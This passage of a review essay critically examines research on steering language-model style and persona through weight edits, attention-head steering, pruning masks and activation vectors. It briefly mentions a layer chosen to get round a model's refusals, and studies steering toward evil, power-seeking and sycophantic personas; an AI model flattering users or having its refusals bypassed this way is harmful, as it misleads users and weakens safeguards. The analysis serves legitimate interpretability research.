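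Each layer yields its own candidate, and GPT-4 picks the one that works best. (The selection instructions in the appendix ask for the layer that best gets round the model's refusals, presumably a leftover from the work on refusal that the method adapts.) Xu and Sheng then edit every matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀW

The term rᵀW measures how much of the matrix's output lies along r, and the edit adds α times that amount. This multiplies the output along r by 1 + α and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign weakens the output along r, and removes it when α = 1.

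This edit amplifies what a layer already writes, whereas a steering vector adds a fixed amount. In the toy model, let r be pure warmth, (1, 0, 0), and let α be 1.2. The edit changes a layer's output of (2, 4, 1) to (4.4, 4, 1), which is warmer, but it changes an output of (−1, 4, 1) to (−2.2, 4, 1), which is blunter. The edited models show the intended style most of the time, so their outputs before the edit presumably already lean toward that style, but the paper includes no test of this. One of its sample answers, for an "optimistic" edit, reads like an ordinary assistant's introduction of itself.

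The main tests cover eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. Some change much more than the manner of writing. The concise prompt limits answers to 50 words, which forces the model to drop content. The prompt for pessimism, a style used in other tests, includes the claims that human existence is meaningless and that technology only speeds up destruction, so a direction made from it will contain opinions as well as a tone.

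GPT-4 rated the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for quality and judged whether each was in the requested style:

| Method | Quality out of 10 | Answers in the style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO fine-tuning | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit with α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit with the best α for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

Xu and Sheng write that the edit matches system prompts on quality and produces the style substantially more often, but in their table the system prompt scores higher on both. The drop in quality to 5.23 at α = 1.0 is also puzzling, because the best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, so a slightly weaker edit did far more damage than the chosen one. Missing style can't explain the drop. The quality score partly counts style, but the original model showed none and still scored 7.89.

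The edit has a clearer advantage when combining styles. Adding the pessimistic and poetic directions gave the mixed style in 95% of answers, and adding the emoji and poetic directions did so in 92%, compared with 75% for a system prompt. However, the judge gave each answer a single yes or no and was told to answer no only if the style was clearly missing, so a poem with no pessimism might have passed.

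Scores on all seven capability benchmarks fell in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Six, including MMLU, fell by between 0.5 and 1.2 points. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 59.1 to 55.6 on Llama and from 60.2 to 56.8 on Qwen. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes the model slightly more willing to assert things it can't support. They may be right, but they don't break the scores down by style, so most of the loss could come from one style. They also don't compare the edit with one using a random direction, or include GSM8K among the benchmarks.

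Their failures are better evidence that style is partly separate from subject matter. When they used the same method to create "a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids", the answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt brought out. The model evidently contained the knowledge, but a single direction couldn't elicit it. The separation isn't complete, though. With a Chinese or French edit and an English prompt, the model still used English for specialist terms such as "Blockchain". When it refused a harmful request, it usually gave its standard refusal without the added style.

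### Three attention heads

Strong steering through the residual stream can make a model incoherent long before its score on a knowledge test drops. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be funny, added a humour vector, and asked it how to recycle household items. At a scale of 1 the answer rambled, and at 2.5 it consisted mostly of the word "like". For five of their six personas (all but hallucination), MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal even at scales where the text was incoherent, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a persona vector has done no harm.

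Izawa and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is the wrong place to intervene because it carries the output of every earlier layer, so a vector taken from it includes a lot besides the persona. Each layer has an attention part, made up of the heads, followed by an MLP, which processes each token separately. To find where the persona first appears, the researchers made a persona vector at the input and output of each part and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The direction in the residual stream drifted through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then stayed nearly constant.

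To find which heads caused the turn, they took each head's contribution to the persona vector of the whole attention part and calculated the dot product of the two. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The total is (3, 0), and the heads score 9, 1.5 and −1.5. The scores always add up to the squared length of the total, here 9, so each one measures how much a head adds to the persona or takes away from it. In both models three heads stood out, and Izawa and colleagues named them Style Modulation Heads. (Llama has 32 heads per layer, but the paper's lists for it include both a head 0 and a head 32, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the numbering.)

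They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream. The table gives each method's average trait score in Qwen, out of 100, over the range where coherence was at least 80. The paper calculates this in two ways. The main calculation uses the best trait score available at each level of coherence, and the figures here come from the second, which gives lower scores:

| Persona added | Residual stream after the MLP | Residual stream after attention | Three heads |
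|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy | 9.6 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| Hallucination | 26.0 | 42.8 | 59.8 |
| Humorous | 10.7 | 12.4 | 40.8 |
| Loser | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Passionate | 90.0 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

The improvement is large for humour and negligible for evil. The result for "loser", a defeatist persona, depends on the calculation. Every score in the table is below 10, but the main calculation gives 50.7, which means the model can express that persona fairly strongly and stay coherent. Steering the heads was also better at suppressing a persona that a system prompt had requested. By the paper's main calculation, which also covers two further methods, steering the heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, where the exceptions were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

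Better coherence did not always come with better capability. According to the captions of the appendix charts, when the researchers added a persona, steering the residual stream preserved MMLU and IFEval scores better than steering the three heads did. According to the main text, this was true only for the harmful personas, and steering the heads did best for the others. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction-following, which is evidence against a clean separation between persona and capability for the harmful personas.

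Of the three papers, this one comes closest to testing whether the heads it found do anything else. The researchers gave Qwen a system prompt asking for the persona and switched off the high-scoring heads in layer 20, then those in layers 15 and 19. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable, and IFEval held up for the first two layers. Switching off random heads left the persona in place, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

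The absence of other effects is less informative, because switching off random heads didn't lower the benchmark scores either. These models can apparently lose a few heads almost anywhere without scoring worse. By the paper's own evidence, MMLU scores also don't always reflect a complete breakdown in the text.

The heads also aren't specific to one persona. The same three in each model affect evil, humour and passion, and which trait appears depends on the vector the experimenter adds. Hallucination in Qwen is an exception, with three different heads in layer 19. The heads may not be specific to style either. All the persona vectors came from system prompts such as "You are a Humorous assistant", and attention heads typically move information from a system prompt to the answer. The same three might also carry an instruction to keep mentioning weddings. Repeating the search with topics instead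 of traits would show whether these heads carry style or general instructions about how to answer.

The persona is harder to localize in larger models. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had such heads in several layers, with no single clear turning point, and in the Qwen model the best layer differed between traits. Steering Gemma's attention outputs didn't reduce coherence even at the highest trait scores, so the loss of coherence that is avoided by steering only three heads may be partly specific to the two smaller models.

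### A subnetwork for each personality

Where the other methods amplify or add something, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, only remove weights. They run the model on a small calibration set, such as questions with answers typical of an introvert, and record the average size of each activation entering a matrix. Each weight then gets an importance score:

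importance = |weight| × average size of the activation it multiplies

Within each row of the matrix, they keep the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. A weight of 0.5 on an activation that averages 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.2 on an activation that averages 4 scores 0.8, so they would keep the smaller weight over the larger one. At their usual setting, they remove 60% of the weights in each matrix. The pattern of kept and removed weights, called a mask, is the persona's "subnetwork". They also try a more elaborate scoring method based on SparseGPT, an existing technique.

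The importance score does not distinguish persona from topic. If the introvert's answers are about reading at home and the extravert's are about parties, the activations for those topics affect which weights are kept.

The masks for opposite personalities are almost the same. Ye and colleagues used the four Myers-Briggs pairs on Llama-2-13B. The masks for introversion and extraversion differed in 1.34% of their entries, and the masks for the other three pairs differed in 0.75% to 1.08%. Two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would differ in 48% of their entries. So most of each "personality subnetwork" is the part of the model that any conversation of this kind would use. The roughly 1% that differs is still around a hundred million weights, which could easily contain a personality but could also contain the difference in topic.

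Another measurement is hard to reconcile with this one. For two similar personas, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the paper reports a Jaccard overlap (the weights that both masks keep, divided by the weights that either keeps) of 0.40 with the simple scoring method. By the same formula, the introvert and extravert masks would overlap by about 0.97. Similar personas should share more of the network than opposite ones, so the calibration texts, or some difference in settings, probably affect the overlap more than the personalities do.

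A contrastive version of the method lowers the overlap between power-seeking and wealth-seeking to between 0.16 and 0.18. It does this by rule, since for opposed personas it excludes from the second mask any weight already in the first. The low overlap is therefore not evidence that the personas were separate in the original model.

The masks change behaviour, though not always by much. With the SparseGPT-based scoring, 75% of attempts to switch the model to a given Myers-Briggs type succeeded, and some of the failures produced a neighbouring type, such as INFJ instead of INFP. On a two-option test of power-seeking, where guessing would give about 50%, Llama-2-13B gave the power-seeking answer 56.5% of the time with the best mask, compared with 41.0% with a prompt and 64.0% with fine-tuning.

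Pruning seems at first to reduce capability only slightly. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 37.8% to 36.9% with one scoring method and 36.2% with the other. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending for a passage, fell from 67.5% to 66.8% and 65.3%. Ye and colleagues describe the losses as at most 1.6%, but the larger HellaSwag loss is 2.2 points. On MMLU, the original model scored only 12.8 points above chance, and the larger loss removed an eighth of that margin. Xu and Sheng measured 69.2% for the chat version of the same model, so the testing procedure probably matters a great deal. Lambert warns that pruning on this scale could damage fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss.

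A mask made from neutral text would be a useful control. If it lowered MMLU by the same amount, the loss would come from pruning in general. It might also shift the personality scores, since removing 60% of the weights could change how a model answers a questionnaire regardless of the text used to select them.

Ye and colleagues tested whether particular matrices cause the change in personality. They applied a mask for INFP, an introverted and feeling type, to Llama-3-8B, then restored the removed weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring a matrix in the MLP of layer 3 changed the ratio of perceiving to judging answers from 15:4 to 6:13, and the ratio of thinking to feeling answers from 3:17 to 9:11. Restoring most attention matrices changed little. This is good evidence that the MLP matrix matters for the persona. But this one matrix affected several traits at once, and the researchers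 didn't measure how restoring it affected MMLU scores or anything else outside the questionnaire.

### Sycophancy in a single matrix

The boldest claim about location comes from Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*. One can write any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input pattern v and adds one output direction u, with strength σ. Noël shrinks or enlarges the dominant piece of a single MLP matrix. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, shrinking it steadily lowered how often the model sided with a mistaken user in a forced choice, and enlarging it produced sycophancy on neutral prompts. Noël sorts models into those that store sycophancy in one layer, those that do so weakly, and those that spread it across layers, and claims that one can predict from the weights alone whether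 editing one layer will work.

The result is strong evidence that the edit can control sycophancy, but poor evidence that the edited part is specialised for it. The method uses no examples of sycophancy to choose the direction. It picks the one along which the matrix has its largest effect, which is likely to matter for many kinds of text, and Noël reports that shrinking it aggressively reduces capability nonlinearly. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit lowered sycophancy and also improved reasoning. Developers would welcome the improvement, but it is still an off-target effect, and it means that the edited part affects reasoning too. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, describes truthfulness and compliance as competing for the same weights.

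The forced-choice test also covers only part of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with users and praising them as separate behaviours, so a model could stop endorsing mistakes after Noël's edit and still flatter users.

These papers disagree about where persona is located. Izawa and colleagues found that steering attention mattered for every trait, including sycophancy, and that steering MLP outputs had almost no effect. Ye and colleagues found the reverse when they restored attention and MLP matrices, and Noël places sycophancy in an MLP. The findings may be compatible, since they come from different models and different kinds of edit. If a behaviour depends on several components in sequence, changing any one of them can alter it, so each group could have found a part that controls it. Trying all three edits on one model, with the same sycophancy questions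 and maths problems, would show whether any of these parts can be changed without affecting reasoning.

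## Separating an author's style from what the text says

Authors tend to write about the same few subjects, so a vector made from one author's texts is likely to contain those subjects as well as the style. Similarly, the toy warmth direction taken from nurses' answers contained more medicine than warmth. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem with their weight-based style vectors, because the same writer answered the same instructions in both styles. Real authors don't write each text in two styles, so the experimenter has to make the second version.

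### How much of an author's identity is the subject

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how large the problem is in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They collected 1,232 abstracts of AI papers by 203 first authors, all from 2022 or earlier so that modern chatbots couldn't have written them. They then built a classifier that compares a new abstract with abstracts by known authors and picks the author of the closest matches. It identified the right author for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

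They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write abstracts for the same papers from bullet-point outlines, without telling it anything about the authors. The classifier still named the right author 31.0% of the time, so more than half of its success doesn't require the author's own prose. Some of the 31.0% could still be style, since an outline may keep a few of the author's favourite terms. Without this control, a researcher could have compared 31.0% with 0.5% and concluded that the model imitates authors well.

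In the reverse test, a fine-tuned model described one author's paper in another author's style, and the classifier recognised the intended author only 0.3% of the time. Either the model couldn't carry a style over to a new subject, or the classifier couldn't recognise an author's style without that author's usual subject. Popp and colleagues say their test can't distinguish the two.

### Keeping the subject out of the vector

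The most direct defence is to match the subject on both sides of the subtraction. Popp and colleagues take three abstracts by an author and subtract the model's own abstract of each paper:

v = (mean activation on the author's abstract) − (mean activation on the model's abstract of the same paper)

Depending on the layers, this did 2 to 4 percentage points better than an older method that contrasts each style with a set of others. The classifier scores text higher when it has the right subject, which should, if anything, have helped the older vectors, because they were less carefully matched.

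The subject should mostly cancel, but every author's vector still contains the difference between human and machine writing, because a person wrote one side and Qwen wrote the other. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this, so their vectors may partly make the model sound like a person in general instead of a particular author. Subtracting the average of all the authors' vectors would remove the shared part. Steering with the wrong author's vector would show how much of the effect comes from that shared part.

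*SteerX* (2025) selects parts of a user's past writing instead of matching whole texts. It estimates which tokens the user's preferences caused, then turns those tokens into a coherent description before making the vector. In a review of a kettle, for example, the word "honestly" may reflect the reviewer's preferences, while "kettle" comes from the product. With two steering methods, this approach improved several measures of similarity to reference texts, including ROUGE, which counts shared words.

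Those scores don't show that the subject matter is gone, because a text can also share words with the reference by covering the same subject. A favourite subject is also a preference, so if a user writes about sailing at every opportunity, a method that keeps whatever the user's preferences caused should keep the sailing. That suits a personal assistant, but the resulting vector mixes topic with style.

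### Rewriting one author's text in another's style

Content is easier to check when the model rewrites an existing text. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B a text by one author and a sample of another author's writing, and asked the models to rewrite the first text in the second author's style. The tests used 3,600 pairs from Reddit, 1,496 from Twitter and 100 longer pieces.

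The A3S method has the model paraphrase a sample of an author's writing with one aspect of its style reversed, such as literal language in place of figurative. It subtracts the average activation of four such paraphrases from the sample's activation to get a vector for that aspect. It then merges the vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, giving more weight to large entries and to vectors that agree with the rest, and chooses a separate scale for each text. A paraphrase probably stays closer to the sample's content than a fresh abstract would, but it may also keep some of the author's phrasing, which the subtraction would then remove along with the subject.

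Tran and colleagues measured style with three embedding models meant to respond to how a text is written, not to its topic. StyleDistance, one of the three, was trained on near-paraphrases in different styles, so it couldn't use topic to tell the styles apart. To check meaning, they compared sentence embeddings of the source and the rewrite, and tested whether each text implied the other. To detect copying, they counted words shared with the target author's sample. The table gives some of the results for Reddit. Every row uses Qwen except the one for TinyStyler, a small model trained specifically for style transfer. StyleCAV is another of the style measures, and a score of 0.5 on it means the styles are unrelated.

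| Method | Style match (StyleCAV) | Similarity of meaning to source | Overlap with author's sample | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to imitate the sample | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| One steering vector | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| TinyStyler | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| A3S | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The prompted model scored well on style largely by copying the sample. With Llama, it had the best style score of all and the worst score for meaning. Copied text is in the author's style, so it can score well even on a style measure that is completely unaffected by topic.

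A3S's low word overlap is good evidence that its vectors bring in little of the author's subject matter, though counting shared words would miss the same subject described in different words. TinyStyler's higher style score is hard to interpret because its outputs are longer, which gives the measure more text to match. In a human comparison on 70 short Reddit items, judges chose A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties.

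The rewrites preserved meaning less well with Llama. On tweets, A3S raised the style score from 0.567 with a single vector to 0.763, but similarity of meaning fell from 0.704 to 0.551. A change of tone alone can lower that similarity, but the score on the implication test also fell, from 0.647 to 0.479, so the rewrites probably lost some content.

#### Which aspects of style moved

Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score how much each paraphrase altered six aspects of style, to check whether the paraphrases changed only what they were supposed to. They also steered Llama with each aspect's vector separately. The style scores below are on a different scale from those above and can be negative.

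| Aspect | Paraphrases in which it changed most | Style match when steered | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% | 0.310 | 0.724 |
| Tone | 93.5% | 0.427 | 0.665 |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 0.333 | 0.727 |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 0.403 | 0.713 |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 0.463 | 0.685 |
| Structure | 25.5% | 0.399 | 0.750 |

The figurative language vector alone did nearly as well on style as the four merged vectors, which scored 0.485. But figurative language was the aspect that changed most in only half of that vector's paraphrases, so the vector must also contain much else. Vocabulary and syntax were among the easiest aspects to isolate, but their vectors steered worst. A3S seems to change many aspects of an author's style together, so the names of the individual vectors shouldn't be taken too literally.

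Tran and colleagues found that the aspect vectors all point in similar directions, and they call the common part an "authorship backbone". Some of this similarity comes from the construction. Every vector is the activation a of the same sample, minus the activation b of a different set of paraphrases. Even if a, b₁ and b₂ were unrelated vectors of equal length, the result would be

cos(a − b₁, a − b₂) = |a|² / (2|a|²) = 0.5

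The researchers acknowledge that the backbone may also contain the difference between the author and the model that wrote the paraphrases. After they removed the backbone, 60% of the pairs of aspects pointed away from each other, which they interpret as conflict between aspects. Arithmetic also explains some of this, because if the part removed is close to the vectors' average, the remainders add up to roughly zero and so must, on average, oppose one another.

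Their steering test is more convincing. The backbone alone gave a style score of 0.267. Adding the merged remainders raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153, so the remainders contain some of the author's style.

### Two unrelated vectors for the same style

Popp and colleagues compared their hand-built vectors with two faster methods. In one, a network predicts a steering vector from three of an author's abstracts. In the other, a similar network predicts the weights of a LoRA adapter. They also trained one ordinary adapter on all the authors together, with the three abstracts in the prompt. The last column shows how often a language model chose the generated abstract over the author's real one.

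| Method | Author recognised, authors seen in training | Author recognised, new authors | Preferred to real abstract, authors seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0% | 22.9% | 97.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.1% | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Hand-built vector | 34.5% | 26.2% | 94.3% |
| Predicted vector | 35.0% | 28.4% | 89.6% |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5% | 31.4% | 91.3% |
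| Trained adapter with examples | 49.8% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | 41.5% | |

The hand-built and predicted vectors were about equally good at producing recognisable abstracts, but the average cosine similarity between them was close to zero (−0.03, −0.05 and −0.04 at the three layers compared). Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can produce an author's style, so there is no need to find one particular direction. They also warn against validating a new style vector by its similarity to an old one. That advice is sound, and it fits Braun's finding that vectors from different prompts pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

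The cosines are weaker evidence against a single style axis than they seem, because neither vector had much effect. Out of 203 abstracts, the classifier recognised 63 with no author information, 70 with the hand-built vector and 71 with the predicted one. Chance alone could easily change such a count by seven. The gains on new authors make it more likely that both vectors have some effect, but that effect could still be the general shift towards human writing.

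Two vectors can also share the part that affects style and still have a cosine near zero. If that part were identical in both vectors but made up only a tenth of each one's length, and the rest was unrelated, the cosine would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The predicted vectors also act at all 36 layers, while the hand-built ones act only at the three layers compared, so some of the predicted vectors' effect may come from other layers.

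If several directions do produce the same style, the experimenter has a choice, and some of them may disturb the content less than others.

Adapters may have an advantage over vectors here because an adapter's effect can vary with what the model is writing. The predicted adapter had the highest recognition rate of the three new methods. But when Popp and colleagues restricted the adapter and the predicted vector to the same three layers, neither was clearly better. The adapter led on recognition by 36.5% to 34.0%, a difference of about five abstracts, and the vector led on preference by 97.5% to 91.3%.

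The trained adapter came much closer to the real authors, and the researchers describe its drop in preference as a loss of quality. They found frequent repetition in its output, so some quality was certainly lost. But the judge compares each abstract with the author's own, and a perfect imitation should win about half of those comparisons. The score of 97.9% with no author information reflects the judge's bias toward machine-written prose. Successful imitation would therefore lower the score from 97.9% to about 50%, which accounts for most of the drop, and only the drop below 50% has to be a loss of quality.

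The abstracts stayed on topic with all of the methods. Another language model was used to check whether each abstract belonged to the same paper as an introduction, and 95.6% to 97.5% passed. The researchers validated this check on randomly mismatched pairs. It would catch an abstract about the wrong paper, but probably not one that misreports a result.

### Taking styles to new tasks and combining them

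A style vector that isn't tied to one subject can still depend on the kind of text it was made from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests 36 stylistic preferences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers made the vectors from short questions on many subjects, from exercise to coffee, so that no one subject would dominate. The vectors for formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the most effective in both models. The researchers then applied the vectors while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails.

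Many styles were weaker in the new texts, especially in summaries. The researchers suggest that summaries are impersonal, so adding a style to them may be unnatural for the models. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style, which had been among the weakest on the original questions, became much stronger. These changes may be partly due to the judges, because one scored the original answers from 0 to 100 and a different one scored the new texts from −2 to 2. Scoring both sets with the same judge would show whether this matters.

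Combining two vectors lowered the average trait score by at least 15 points with every method tested. One method makes the vectors orthogonal by removing the second vector's component along the first. On Qwen, it gave an average trait score of 46.8 and a coherence score of 36.8, compared with 45.4 and 47.9 for averaging the vectors. Making the vectors orthogonal evidently didn't make the styles independent. The coherence comparison isn't quite fair, because averaging also halves the strength of each vector.

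With four vectors at once, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. When the researchers scaled each vector to length one and averaged them, the text stayed coherent but the styles still faded. Averaging would weaken the styles even if they didn't interfere with each other, because the average of four unit vectors at right angles is half as long as one of them and gives each style a quarter of its usual strength. The researchers recognise that the steering strength probably has to rise with the number of vectors. Until someone tests that, it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from interference rather than averaging.

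### When steering changes the facts

The 36-style study scored style and coherence, neither of which would reveal a wrong name or order number. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* tests for such errors in customer support. Its system replaces the details in a customer's message, such as "Alex" and "ORD-1234", with placeholders. It then steers the reply towards an empathetic or formal style and puts the details back wherever the model used a placeholder.

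In two of the six Llama models tested, the share of named entities in the reply that the customer had never mentioned quickly plateaued as steering got stronger. The steering vectors came from examples that already contained placeholders, so the added entities can't be specific facts left over from those examples. Removing facts from a style vector therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will leave the facts in the answer unchanged.

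Restoring the details afterwards helped very little. In 100 test cases on Llama 2-7B-Chat, the full system's empathetic replies contained 0.56% of the recorded details, compared with none for steering alone. At seven or eight details per message, that is about four details in 100 replies. Including the formal replies raises the full system's figure to 1.9%. In the larger study, the best of the six models reached 3.7%. The measure is harsh, since the recorded details include labels for the customer's mood and urgency that a good reply needn't repeat, but the system still kept few of the details it was built to preserve. The researchers attribute this to the models leaving out the placeholders. Both versions in the comparison used steering, so finding out whether steering caused the omissions would require running the same messages without it.

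The researchers also report that restoring facts did not detectably weaken the style, but the style was weak to begin with. In three of the six models, the formal replies scored higher on a count of empathetic words than the empathetic replies did.

### A vector for the topic itself

All of these studies aim to keep topic out of the vector. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) instead made topic vectors and combined them with separate vectors for the output language. Language is an extreme case of how a text is written apart from what it says, so it is where one would most expect content and manner to be separable.

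For 72 words such as "animal", the researchers collected ten sentences containing the word in each of five languages: English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They made each topic vector by subtracting the activations for contrasting sentences from the activations for these sentences. The contrasting sentences were either about an opposite, such as "bad" for "good", or taken from a general set. They then gave four large models open-ended prompts like "They adopted a" in each language, and added a topic vector and a language vector. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word without stuttering or nonsense.

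Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the answer were in another language, so a topic vector captures more than the words of its source language. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, and adding a language vector could bring them closer. The topic vectors therefore also contained some information about language, whereas the concern with author vectors is that they contain information about topic as well as style.

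One mention of an animal counts as success, so the measure is easy to meet. It doesn't show whether the topic vector also changed the sentence's tone or length.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether a model represents a fact and its language as separate parts that add up. Write h for the activation on a prompt about the capital of Canada. If the parts are separate, then

h(English prompt) = h(Ottawa) + h(English)

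h(Dutch prompt) = h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

Any weighted average of the two activations should then keep Ottawa and change only the mix of languages. Across a set of capital cities, averaging changed the output language without a significant loss of accuracy. This is the expected result if language and answer are represented separately, but both activations lead to the right answer on their own, so their average might too even if language and answer aren't separate.

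A harder test would take the difference between the Dutch and English versions of a prompt about France and add it to the English prompt about Canada. If the model then answered correctly in Dutch, the language part would have worked without a Dutch version of the fact about Canada. An equivalent test for authors would make a vector from someone's writing on one subject, use it on another, and score the result with a style measure that doesn't reward the original subject.
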